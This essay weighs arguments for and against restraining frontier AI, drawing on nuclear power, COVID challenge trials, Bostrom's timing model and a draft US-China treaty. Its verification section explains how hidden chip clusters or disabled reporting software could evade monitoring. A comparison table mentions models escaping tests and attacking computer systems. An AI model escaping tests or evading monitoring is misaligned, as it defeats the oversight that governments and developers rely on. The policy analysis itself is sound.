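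We can test his argument with the earlier example, by the same standard as the others. With the rule, the overall risk is 20 − 14*p* per cent. If the government repeals it, the leader's own risk returns to 10 per cent and its chance of winning rises from *p* to *q*, so the overall risk is 20 − 10*q* per cent. Repeal therefore reduces the overall risk only if *q* is more than 1.4 times *p*. If the leader already has a 75 per cent chance of winning under the rule, repeal must backfire, because *q* would have to exceed 105 per cent, which is impossible. With a starting chance of 50 per cent, repeal reduces the risk only if it raises that chance above 70 per cent.

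Abiri is right that racing can backfire, but he goes too far when he writes that each nation's sprint "guarantees collective vulnerability". His own evidence also creates a problem for his argument, because if AI spreads between countries within months, a country gains little by racing but also gains less by regulating alone. Less careful developers elsewhere will soon have the same capabilities. Regulating alone works better if those developers depend on copying the leader.

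## The jeopardy argument and the cost of restraint

A rule could slow AI as its supporters hoped, without helping a more reckless rival, and still be a mistake if it caused too many losses elsewhere. Jeopardy arguments are about those losses. For example, even if a two-year pause made AI safer, patients whom AI could have cured might die in the meantime.

Critics who make the jeopardy argument against AI regulation usually say that it would threaten lives, economic growth, national security or liberty, and each claim needs different evidence. Critics who say that a rule will lead to more deaths have to estimate how many deaths the delayed technology would have prevented, then subtract any that the restraint prevents. Those who cite security have to show that being ahead in AI protects a country and that the rule would remove that protection. Those who cite liberty have to show what powers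 the government would need to enforce the rule, and that milder powers would not be enough.

Any estimate of the growth lost to restraint has to be net, because investors and engineers who leave one industry usually move to another. The net loss could still be very large. Suppose AI raised growth from 3 to 30 per cent a year, the tenfold acceleration that Erdil and Besiroglu consider plausible. While the fast growth lasted, a one-year delay would leave the economy about a fifth smaller than it would otherwise have been (1.03 ÷ 1.30 = 0.79).

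### Civil nuclear power

Nuclear power is probably the most expensive example of restraint, though people disagree about how much of the expense came from regulation. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight has made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build, and that limits on nuclear power sometimes cause a country tens of billions of dollars in losses and thousands of deaths a year.

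Engineers usually get better at building something as they build more of it. The learning rate is the percentage by which the cost falls each time total capacity doubles. Lang (2016), in *Nuclear power learning rates*, puts the rate for nuclear plants at 23 per cent in the United States until about 1970, and at 27 to 35 per cent in the other countries he studied, except India. Costs then started to rise with each doubling in every country he studied except South Korea. The rate became −94 per cent in the United States and −82 per cent in Germany. After three doublings, a plant that cost $1,000 per kilowatt would cost about $460 at a learning rate of 23 per cent and about $7,300 at −94 per cent.

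The deaths come from the fuels that countries burned instead of using nuclear power. By a widely used estimate, coal power kills roughly 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while gas kills about 3 and nuclear power far fewer than one. A large reactor generates about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing its output with coal kills about 200 people a year, and replacing it with gas kills about 25.

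Lang (2017), in *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960’s*, concludes that if the early trend had continued, nuclear power could now cost about a tenth as much and could have prevented up to 10 million deaths between 1980 and 2015, or about 280,000 a year. If each large reactor running in place of coal prevented 200 deaths a year, this would have required about 1,400 extra reactors throughout the period. The world today has a little over 400. Fewer would have been needed if they had replaced dirtier coal plants, but the estimate of 10 million deaths is best read as an upper limit. It also assumes that costs would have kept falling for decades at a rate measured on the first few plants.

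Safety rules certainly contributed to the reversal around 1970. When a rule changed while a plant was half built, the builder might have to redo finished work while paying interest on its loans. But interest rates also rose steeply in the 1970s, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, so the timing of the reversal does not establish its cause. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the rise in American reactor costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of that supervision may have been a response to safety rules, which makes the effect of the rules hard to isolate. South Korea also regulated its reactors, but its costs did not soar, which suggests that costs depended on how a country regulated and built.

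Markets explain more of the recent closures. The former nuclear regulator Jeffrey Merrifield (2020) told a House committee that in many cases owners had closed American plants because of cheap natural gas, subsidised renewable power or both. Germany's phase-out was more clearly a political decision. Merrifield cited a December 2019 study of it that estimated that the fossil fuels burned in place of nuclear power were killing about 1,100 more people a year.

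A full account of the cost of restricting nuclear power would also subtract the harm from accidents that strict rules prevented. Nuclear power achieved its excellent safety record under close regulation, and nobody knows how safe it would have been with less. Still, laxer rules would have had to cause a great many deaths to match the number caused by coal.

### Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines

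In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait for some of them to catch the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately expose volunteers to the disease, so they need far fewer people and can finish in about two months. The organisation 1DaySooner found 38,000 people in 166 countries willing to take part in challenge trials for COVID-19. The first such trial took place only after ordinary trials had led to the approval of several vaccines.

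AI Impacts estimates that challenge trials would have saved two months if preparations had been complete by July 2020, when Pfizer and Moderna began their final trials. A riskier plan would have saved six months by exposing volunteers to sick people in March, without first manufacturing the virus and working out a safe dose.

To calculate the lives lost per month, AI Impacts took an estimate of the pandemic's total cost to the United States and divided it evenly over 25 months. Its alternative method compares American deaths in the year before vaccines became widely available with deaths in the year after.

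| Time saved | American deaths avoided, from the average monthly toll | American deaths avoided, comparing the two years | Money saved in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 90,000 to 110,000 | 20,000 | $0.8 to $1.8 trillion |
| 6 months | 260,000 to 340,000 | 60,000 | $2.4 to $5.3 trillion |

The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of about five. AI Impacts thinks both are too low, partly because the worst months in the United States came just before vaccines were widely available. But they may instead be too high. Preparing a challenge trial usually takes 12 to 18 months and at best eight, so researchers who started when the virus was identified in January 2020 would not have been ready by July. AI Impacts found no detailed plan for the six-month version. It also acknowledges that factories might not have been ready to make the vaccines and that more people might have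 refused a vaccine that seemed rushed. People vaccinated earlier would also have lost some of their protection earlier.

Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a separate estimate that challenge trials would have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. Even the lower figure far outweighs the risk to a few dozen informed volunteers. This is a strong case that caution led to avoidable deaths, if the trials could have started in time.

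Between 1954 and 1971, researchers deliberately gave hepatitis to mentally disabled children at the Willowbrook School in New York. Scandals like this led Congress in 1974 to require review boards, which decide whether research on people is ethical. The boards have protected many people since. The harm from slow vaccine trials came from one application of this system, so it does not show that medicine would be better off without the boards.

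### When caution is hard to reverse

The cost of restraint also depends on how long it lasts, and a government may find it hard to relax a rule that has become too strict. No American reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* attributes this to a "regulatory ratchet", in which officials kept adding requirements until new plants were no longer economical.

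Officials have little reason to loosen such rules. A review board that approves a trial in which someone dies will face public anger, whereas nobody can identify the patients who die because a board refused a good trial. Restraint also prevents people from gathering some of the evidence that could justify ending it. Utilities that build few reactors do not learn to build them cheaply, and the high price then seems to justify building none.

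But rules can also loosen. American officials relaxed the recombinant DNA rules after scientists had worked under them safely. This suggests that restraint is easier to reverse if it allows enough careful work to show whether the danger is real. A fixed end date does not guarantee that a restriction will lapse, since Congress has renewed its one-year rider against embryo editing every year since 2015.

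### Bostrom's case for launching early

Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about extinction, has made the most developed jeopardy argument about AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He argues that waiting is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

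He considers only the interests of people already alive. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years on average. If launching it carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, their life expectancy rises if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97 per cent is worth taking. If superintelligence would add only 20 years instead, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

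That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research steadily reduces the risk. The best waiting time in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the logarithm is zero or negative, the model recommends launching at once. With a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105 and the best wait is about eight months.

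| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The wait is longest when the risk is high and falls fairly slowly. Waiting achieves little if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it very quickly. The length of the wait also depends on how people value their future. For someone who discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, but it falls to zero if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good.

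In a more elaborate version, researchers learn fastest once they can test the finished system. Bostrom therefore favours developing the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He stresses that the models do not support any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do harm.

His constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A yearly rate of 2.5 per cent gives the right average of 40 remaining years of life, but only about 0.8 per cent of people actually die each year, because most deaths come late in life. If research cuts the risk by a tenth each year, launching immediately is best under his formula when the risk is below about 19 per cent. With the actual death rate, that threshold falls to about 6 per cent.

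Other critics object to what the model leaves out. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit pointed out that people want things besides their own healthy years, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not think ethics is only about the interests of existing people, and that it is useful to examine one part at a time.

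Another commenter calculated how a little concern for future generations would change the result. In the case with a 20 per cent risk and an eight-month wait, people willing to give up a tenth of their expected lifespan to protect future generations would wait about 11 years. They would still expect to live about 1,000 more years, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom writes nothing about consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but people who do not want superintelligence would face the danger anyway. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds it. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can analyse a choice without deciding who should make it. That is true, but the complaint still applies to anyone who acts on the analysis.

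### How much safety would pay for a year's delay?

In a simpler calculation, the disagreement is over how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. Our World in Data counts 63 million deaths in 2025, in a population of about 8.2 billion. Suppose that AI would prevent every death as soon as it arrived, and that all present lives count equally. A year's delay would then result in 63 million deaths that AI would have prevented. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives on average, so the delay would save as many lives as it loses if it reduced the risk by 63 ÷ 82, or about 0.77 percentage points.

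The same method gives very different answers under other assumptions.

| What counts, and what AI would do | Break-even fall in extinction risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Present lives; AI prevents every death | 0.77 |
| Present lives; AI prevents one death in ten | 0.08 |
| Years of life; AI gives each person it saves 10 more years | 0.19 |
| Years of life; AI gives everyone 1,400 years | 0.77 |
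| Present lives and everyone born in the next century; AI prevents every death | 0.3 |
| All future people; AI ends other risks of extinction | 0.03 |

Most people who die are old, so a cure that doesn't stop ageing gives them fewer extra years than the average living person would lose in an extinction. The figure of 0.19 comes from assuming that each person saved gains 10 years and that each person would lose 40 in an extinction. If AI also stopped ageing, young and old would have equally long lives ahead of them, and the figure would return to 0.77.

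Counting the roughly 12 billion people likely to be born in the next hundred years makes extinction much worse but doesn't change how many people die during the delay. If all future people count, the deaths during a year's delay matter little compared with humanity's survival. The main risk of waiting is then that something else destroys civilisation first. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at about 1 in 30 over a century, or 0.03 percentage points a year. On this view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the danger from AI by more than that. Even so, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, since at some point further waiting stops helping.

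The benefit of a delay depends on how large the risk is and how fast research reduces it. If the risk is 10 per cent and a year of research cuts it by a tenth, the gain is one percentage point, enough to justify the delay on every row of the table. If the risk is 1 per cent, the gain is 0.1 points, and whether that justifies the delay depends on whose lives count and how much AI would help them. On the most demanding assumptions, a two-month delay, roughly what forecasters expect from Amodei's proposed waiting period, would lead to up to 10 million deaths and would need to reduce the risk by about 0.13 points to be justified.

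No technology would prevent every death on its first day, and a limit on frontier AI would not stop doctors from using existing models or researchers from building specialised medical ones. The true harm from delay is therefore probably well below the figure in the top row. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of developing AI further, which stops during a pause, from the danger of existing systems, which continues. A month's delay is worth taking only if the resulting research removes more danger from later development than the month of waiting adds.

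### National security

The most serious security argument is that a country might never recover from falling behind. If the first superintelligence gave its owner a decisive military advantage, a government that slowed down and let a rival build it first could not correct the mistake later. Bostrom adds that advanced AI could help defend against new biological weapons, so a pause would leave people exposed to them for longer.

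On the other side, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats superintelligence itself as a danger, and rejects discounting it because people cannot yet imagine it. Nobody could have pictured viruses before modern medicine, but biological warfare became a real threat. A country that wins the race but loses control of its AI has not made itself secure. Focusing on one country's lead also leaves out the possibility that rivals slow down together.

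Exempting the armed forces from a pause would avoid some of the military disadvantage, but Bostrom warns that developers might then move into secret military work, where AI would have more destructive uses and less public oversight. That could also make it easier for a small group to seize power.

### Liberty and surveillance

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose warned that the global government needed to enforce a ban on AI would "greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny". Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, thought an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state. They reasoned that chips and methods keep improving, so someone could eventually build a dangerous system on a personal computer, and a government could prevent this only by monitoring everyone. Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he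 did not think the evidence showed that it was.

AI Impacts replies that governments have held back nuclear power and several other technologies for about 50 years using ordinary laws and agencies. Frontier AI depends on large data centres and a few chipmakers, so inspectors could monitor those without reading anybody's messages. AI Impacts also expects methods to improve much more slowly during a long pause, as money and talent move elsewhere.

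Each side is describing a different kind of rule. A two-year limit on the largest training runs would require records of chip sales and access to large data centers. This would intrude on a few companies, but most people would hardly notice it. A ban meant to last for centuries might one day have to cover devices that people keep at home. AI Impacts acknowledges that there is much less historical evidence about thousand-year pauses, but doubts that a police state would be easier to maintain for that long than ordinary regulation.

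Unrestrained AI can threaten liberty as well. A government with highly capable AI could monitor its citizens far more thoroughly than an inspectorate for data centres could, and it would need fewer soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders. Anyone making the liberty argument therefore has to compare the powers needed to enforce a limit on AI with the powers governments and companies would gain without one.

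Some people fear instead that a world without advanced AI would decline. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in 2023 that without AI there was at least a 50 per cent chance that people would "end up dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20 per cent, and still thought short, carefully designed pauses could help. AI Impacts considers his 50 per cent far too high and points out that the American economy kept growing after nuclear construction stalled, because other industries continued to innovate. That is good evidence that a country can survive the loss of one promising technology, but weaker evidence that it can survive the loss of one that might have sped up all the others.

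### Why successful restraint can cost more

The longer and more completely a rule holds back a valuable technology, the more people may lose. Anyone who cites nuclear power or challenge trials as proof that people can resist a tempting technology also has to consider what was lost. Critics who drop the inevitability argument because of these cases can still use them to make the jeopardy argument.

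The dispute over reactor costs therefore affects both arguments. If safety rules caused most of the increase, nuclear power is strong evidence that regulation can stop a valuable technology and that stopping it can kill people. If poor management and cheap gas were mainly responsible, it is weaker evidence for both claims.

Effective restraint does not always mean giving up much, though. The ban on supersonic flight over land probably prevented few profitable flights. A developer's incentive to build a technology can also be a poor guide to how much everyone else would gain from it. Several governments badly wanted nuclear weapons but stopped short of building them, and the rest of the world is probably safer as a result.

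## How far the historical record applies to AI

Frontier AI shares some features with most technologies people have tried to restrain, but closely matches none of them. Training a frontier model takes scarce equipment, much as building a nuclear weapon takes enriched uranium, but anyone who obtains the finished model can copy it as easily as an encryption program. In the table, "harder" means that AI looks harder to restrain than the technologies it is compared with.

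| Feature | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Past cases | Restraint looks | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private profit | Companies already sell it on a huge scale | Supersonic airliners lost money; few people would pay for embryo editing | Harder | Hardly |
| Military value | Useful for cyberattacks, intelligence and planning | Germ weapons were unreliable in battle | Harder | Yes: a lead may or may not be decisive |
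| Capable developers | A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese | Few countries could enrich uranium; many clinics could edit an embryo | Easier | Yes: others may be close behind |
| Physical bottleneck | Thousands of specialised chips | Scarce uranium slowed nuclear programmes; nothing slowed the copying of encryption software | Easier | Yes: training keeps getting cheaper |
| Detectability | Outsiders can see a large data centre but not what it is computing | Nobody can hide a sonic boom; a germ-weapons plant can pass for a vaccine factory | Mixed | Yes: nobody has tried monitoring at this scale |
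| Substitutes | Existing models and specialised AI serve many purposes | Ordinary jets and embryo screening gave most customers what they needed | Mixed | Yes: nothing else promises to automate research |
| Stage of development | A large industry | Scientists held back geoengineering and recombinant DNA early on | Harder | Only for superintelligence, which does not exist yet |
| Visible harm | Models have escaped from tests and attacked computer systems, without mass casualties | Booms broke windows in Oklahoma City | Mixed | Yes: people disagree about what the incidents show |
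| Tolerable leakage | Perhaps none | Three edited children put nobody else in danger | Harder | Yes: it depends on what a single system could do |

The entries on developers and chips are disputed mainly because they may not stay true for long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They suggest a joint American and Chinese pause might gain a couple of years before a developer in a third country caught up.

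The amount of visible harm from AI could change quickly. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power and challenge trials still cite the Fukushima accident and the Tuskegee syphilis study, though it is unsure whether such events cause opposition or just illustrate it. A serious AI accident might make strict rules popular, but those rules would not necessarily be good. Much of the public took Chernobyl as a reason to have no nuclear reactors, although it was a reason to make them safer.

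### Why AI may be harder to restrain

Most earlier restraints closed off one product or one use. A limit on frontier AI would affect programmers, doctors and armies at the same time, so more people have a reason to oppose it. The potential gain is also larger and easier for a company to keep. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated in 2023 that if AI software became as efficient as the human brain, the hardware to do one worker's job would cost an employer about $15,000 once, instead of a salary every year. By contrast, much of the benefit of nuclear power was cleaner air, which utilities could not sell.

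AI Impacts doubts that a taboo like the one that held back geoengineering research would work for AI. Only a few scientists were working on geoengineering at the time, whereas many people have already built careers in AI. Restricting sales also might not slow AI development as much as it slowed nuclear power, because an AI company can improve a model by using it internally.

Its most serious caution concerns leakage, where some groups evade a ban. The harm from nuclear waste grows roughly in line with the number of power plants, so a rule that prevents most plants prevents most of the harm. But a single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Suppose 20 groups want to build one, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of evading a ban. On average the ban stops 19 of them, but the chance that at least one evades it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The ban could still be worthwhile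 because groups working in hiding would probably take longer, which would delay the danger without removing it.

Outside pressure and worries about risk were decisive in only a few of the cases in Matthijs Maas's survey, so it gives little reason to think that fear of harm can hold back a technology as valuable as AI.

### Why AI may be easier to restrain

The best reason to think AI can be restrained is that frontier training currently needs thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Only a few companies can afford this, and governments know who they are. Encryption and embryo editing were not confined to a few known companies in this way, and anyone with a computer could copy encryption software.

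Governments also routinely restrict valuable activities. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the website of the 2025 superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that no American company may enrich uranium without government oversight, and that every state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. It calls much of this regulation excessive but treats it as proof that governments can slow a technology down. These examples are good evidence about rules within one country but weaker evidence about restraint between rivals, because licensing hairdressers doesn't give a foreign power an advantage.

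They also argue that a ban could be narrow. People could keep using today's chatbots, and companies could keep developing self-driving cars and, with oversight, medical AI. Few people have dozens of top AI chips at home, so most would notice only that chatbots were improving more slowly. Restraint would then require less sacrifice than indicated in the table's first row, although investors who have paid for data centres in the hope of much better models would still lose a great deal.

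### How to check an AI agreement

Inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what people are doing with them. A registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. Starting one for new chips would be fairly easy, because only a few factories make them. Chips already sold would be harder to register. Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would fail because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips, so they propose that police and intelligence agencies search for undeclared chips using sales records, informants and electricity use. Old chips would matter even after new ones vastly outnumbered them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total.

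Site inspections would address the second question. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and confirm that nobody has moved them, but will find it harder to tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. A lot of current training consists of letting a model attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever worked, which looks much like ordinary use. According to AI Impacts, a half-built nuclear plant is easy to recognise, but a data centre training an AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. Inspectors might also learn commercial or military secrets, which was one of the American objections to inspecting biological laboratories.

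Chips that report their own activity would reduce the need for on-site inspections. But the technology is at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some versions by refusing to update the chip's software.

Power monitoring is good at finding the largest sites, because they use as much electricity as a city. It shows a site's size but not its purpose, and it can miss a small site or one next to a factory that uses a lot of power.

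Embedded evaluators could see what other inspectors cannot, such as whether a company is using an unreleased model to design its successor, but they can't help with undeclared projects. Lifland supports requiring companies to accept embedded evaluators. He also thinks governments should be able to block dangerous training, but expects disputes over which models are too dangerous because the science of measuring that risk is so immature.

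If someone hid 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $31 million at 2025 prices, the site would use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes, which would be easy to overlook. At roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip, it could finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. That is about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1, so the result would be a capable model but nowhere near the frontier. A run of 10²⁶ operations, closer to the scale of recent frontier models, would take more than three years.

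More efficient training methods would undermine this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three every year. After five years at that rate, the larger run would need 1/243 as many operations, and the hidden site could finish it in about five days. An agreement that relies on counting chips therefore has to slow research on training methods too, or keep lowering its limits until it covers computers that ordinary people own.

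### The 2025 draft treaty

Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, drafted a treaty that is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead it and be the only initial members of its executive council. Each could carry out its own checks on the other.

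The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, making it illegal to train another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any set of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the upper limit. The limits are deliberately low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to produce something dangerous.

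Scher and colleagues recognise that restricting research is usually a bad idea, but they think the treaty would fail without such restrictions. A single discovery can matter a great deal. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress. The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or undermines verification, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used only approved methods.

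Governments would enforce the research limits through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a reason for doubt, since it employed at least as many people and its size stayed hidden for years. But no inspectors were looking for it, and AI researchers outside secret state projects change jobs and talk to one another.

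The draft relies on export controls and sanctions against countries that stay out of the treaty or break it, and then on unspecified measures to "disrupt, slow, or impede" their AI development. Those measures could include sabotage or military force, which would be very dangerous against a nuclear power.

One objection is that no government would sign the treaty. The draft acknowledges that the political will doesn't exist yet, and proposes starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. It also acknowledges that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead.

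A second objection is that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that if someone built a controllable superintelligence, on current trends between one and ten people might end up controlling it. This is a good reply if superintelligence is coming soon, but if it is decades away, the treaty would create intrusive powers long before they were needed.

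Others might think the draft too lenient because it leaves the chips in place. A country that openly withdrew could start a huge training run at once. If everyone had scrapped their chips, it might need a decade to rebuild first. Scher and colleagues answer that good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

Dario Amodei's objections to a pause would also apply to this treaty, but his fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first is a weaker objection to an agreement that binds China, unless China cheats. Lifland disagrees with him and would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as he could without letting China win.

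The draft treaty may already be out of date. The 2025 proposal said the treaty would work if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that once AI could do a large part of AI research, limiting training would no longer be enough and governments would have to control how people used existing models. METR estimates that AI's help has already sped up Anthropic's progress, so a treaty written today would probably need stricter checks on the use of models than the draft contains.

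### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in Beijing in May, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In September, at the White House, they set up a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the two governments have not agreed to any limits.

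*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical written versions. The American text calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese text calls it AI, but both describe an exchange of views on "risks and benefits". Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had publicly explained by 17 November who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

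Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that their dialogue involves no commitment to slow development.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This was a change for Trump, who had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. But Trump did not define superintelligence, and the United States had tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting.

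The next day Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). His wording left the scope unclear. He referred to "any military decisions", but then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026), which would allow AI to act alone in minor actions.

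China's official account does not confirm the agreement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes no joint commitment on military AI and reports only that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. A week later, neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

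These talks resemble the transparency measures that Scher and colleagues propose as a first step. The talks are some evidence against the claim that the two countries cannot cooperate on AI at all, but no evidence that the countries would accept limits. Unlike these talks, the Biological Weapons Convention produced a written promise that its members could accuse one another of breaking, even though it has no inspectors.

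### Release, training, research and military use

A government could restrain AI at several points, and the historical evidence that restraint works is best for controls on what companies may release. Governments have kept unapproved drugs off the market for decades, and the United States kept supersonic airliners from flying fast over land for more than fifty years. A national law can control releases without help from abroad. But it does not stop a company from using an unreleased model itself. And once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, a ban cannot recall them, just as the American government could not recall the encryption program PGP.

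The nuclear record offers some support for limiting AI training, as long as training depends on scarce chips that governments can track. The support is incomplete because most countries that gave up the bomb could rely on an ally or faced no serious threat, and the countries that already had the bomb kept it. None of the cases compared here involved rival powers freezing the main product of a large and profitable industry. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA shows that researchers can stop for a few months when they agree that they should. That pause is closer to a short, fixed delay before a training run than to the 2025 draft treaty.

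Limits on using AI to do AI research have the least historical precedent. The work happens on the same chips that serve customers, so only people inside the company can see it. As with the Biological Weapons Convention, whether an activity is allowed depends on its purpose. Voluntary restraint may be possible among a few companies that know one another. Lifland reports that Anthropic has promised to try waiting 14 days before using a new model in research. But a company that falls behind will have a strong motive to shorten the wait, and its rivals might never find out.

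Whether a military restriction holds has depended on how much armies lose by obeying it. In the Second World War the major powers mostly kept the ban on gas, which limited them little, but abandoned the submarine rules, which limited them severely. A rule that humans must approve every strike could fail as the submarine rules did if AI's main advantage is speed. It would also be hard to check, because a bomb crater doesn't show whether an officer considered the target or approved a hundred targets in a minute. Decisions to launch nuclear weapons are a more promising place to start, because a mistake would be catastrophic for both sides and neither gains much from deciding a few seconds sooner. Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of those decisions, and the White House put the agreement in writing.
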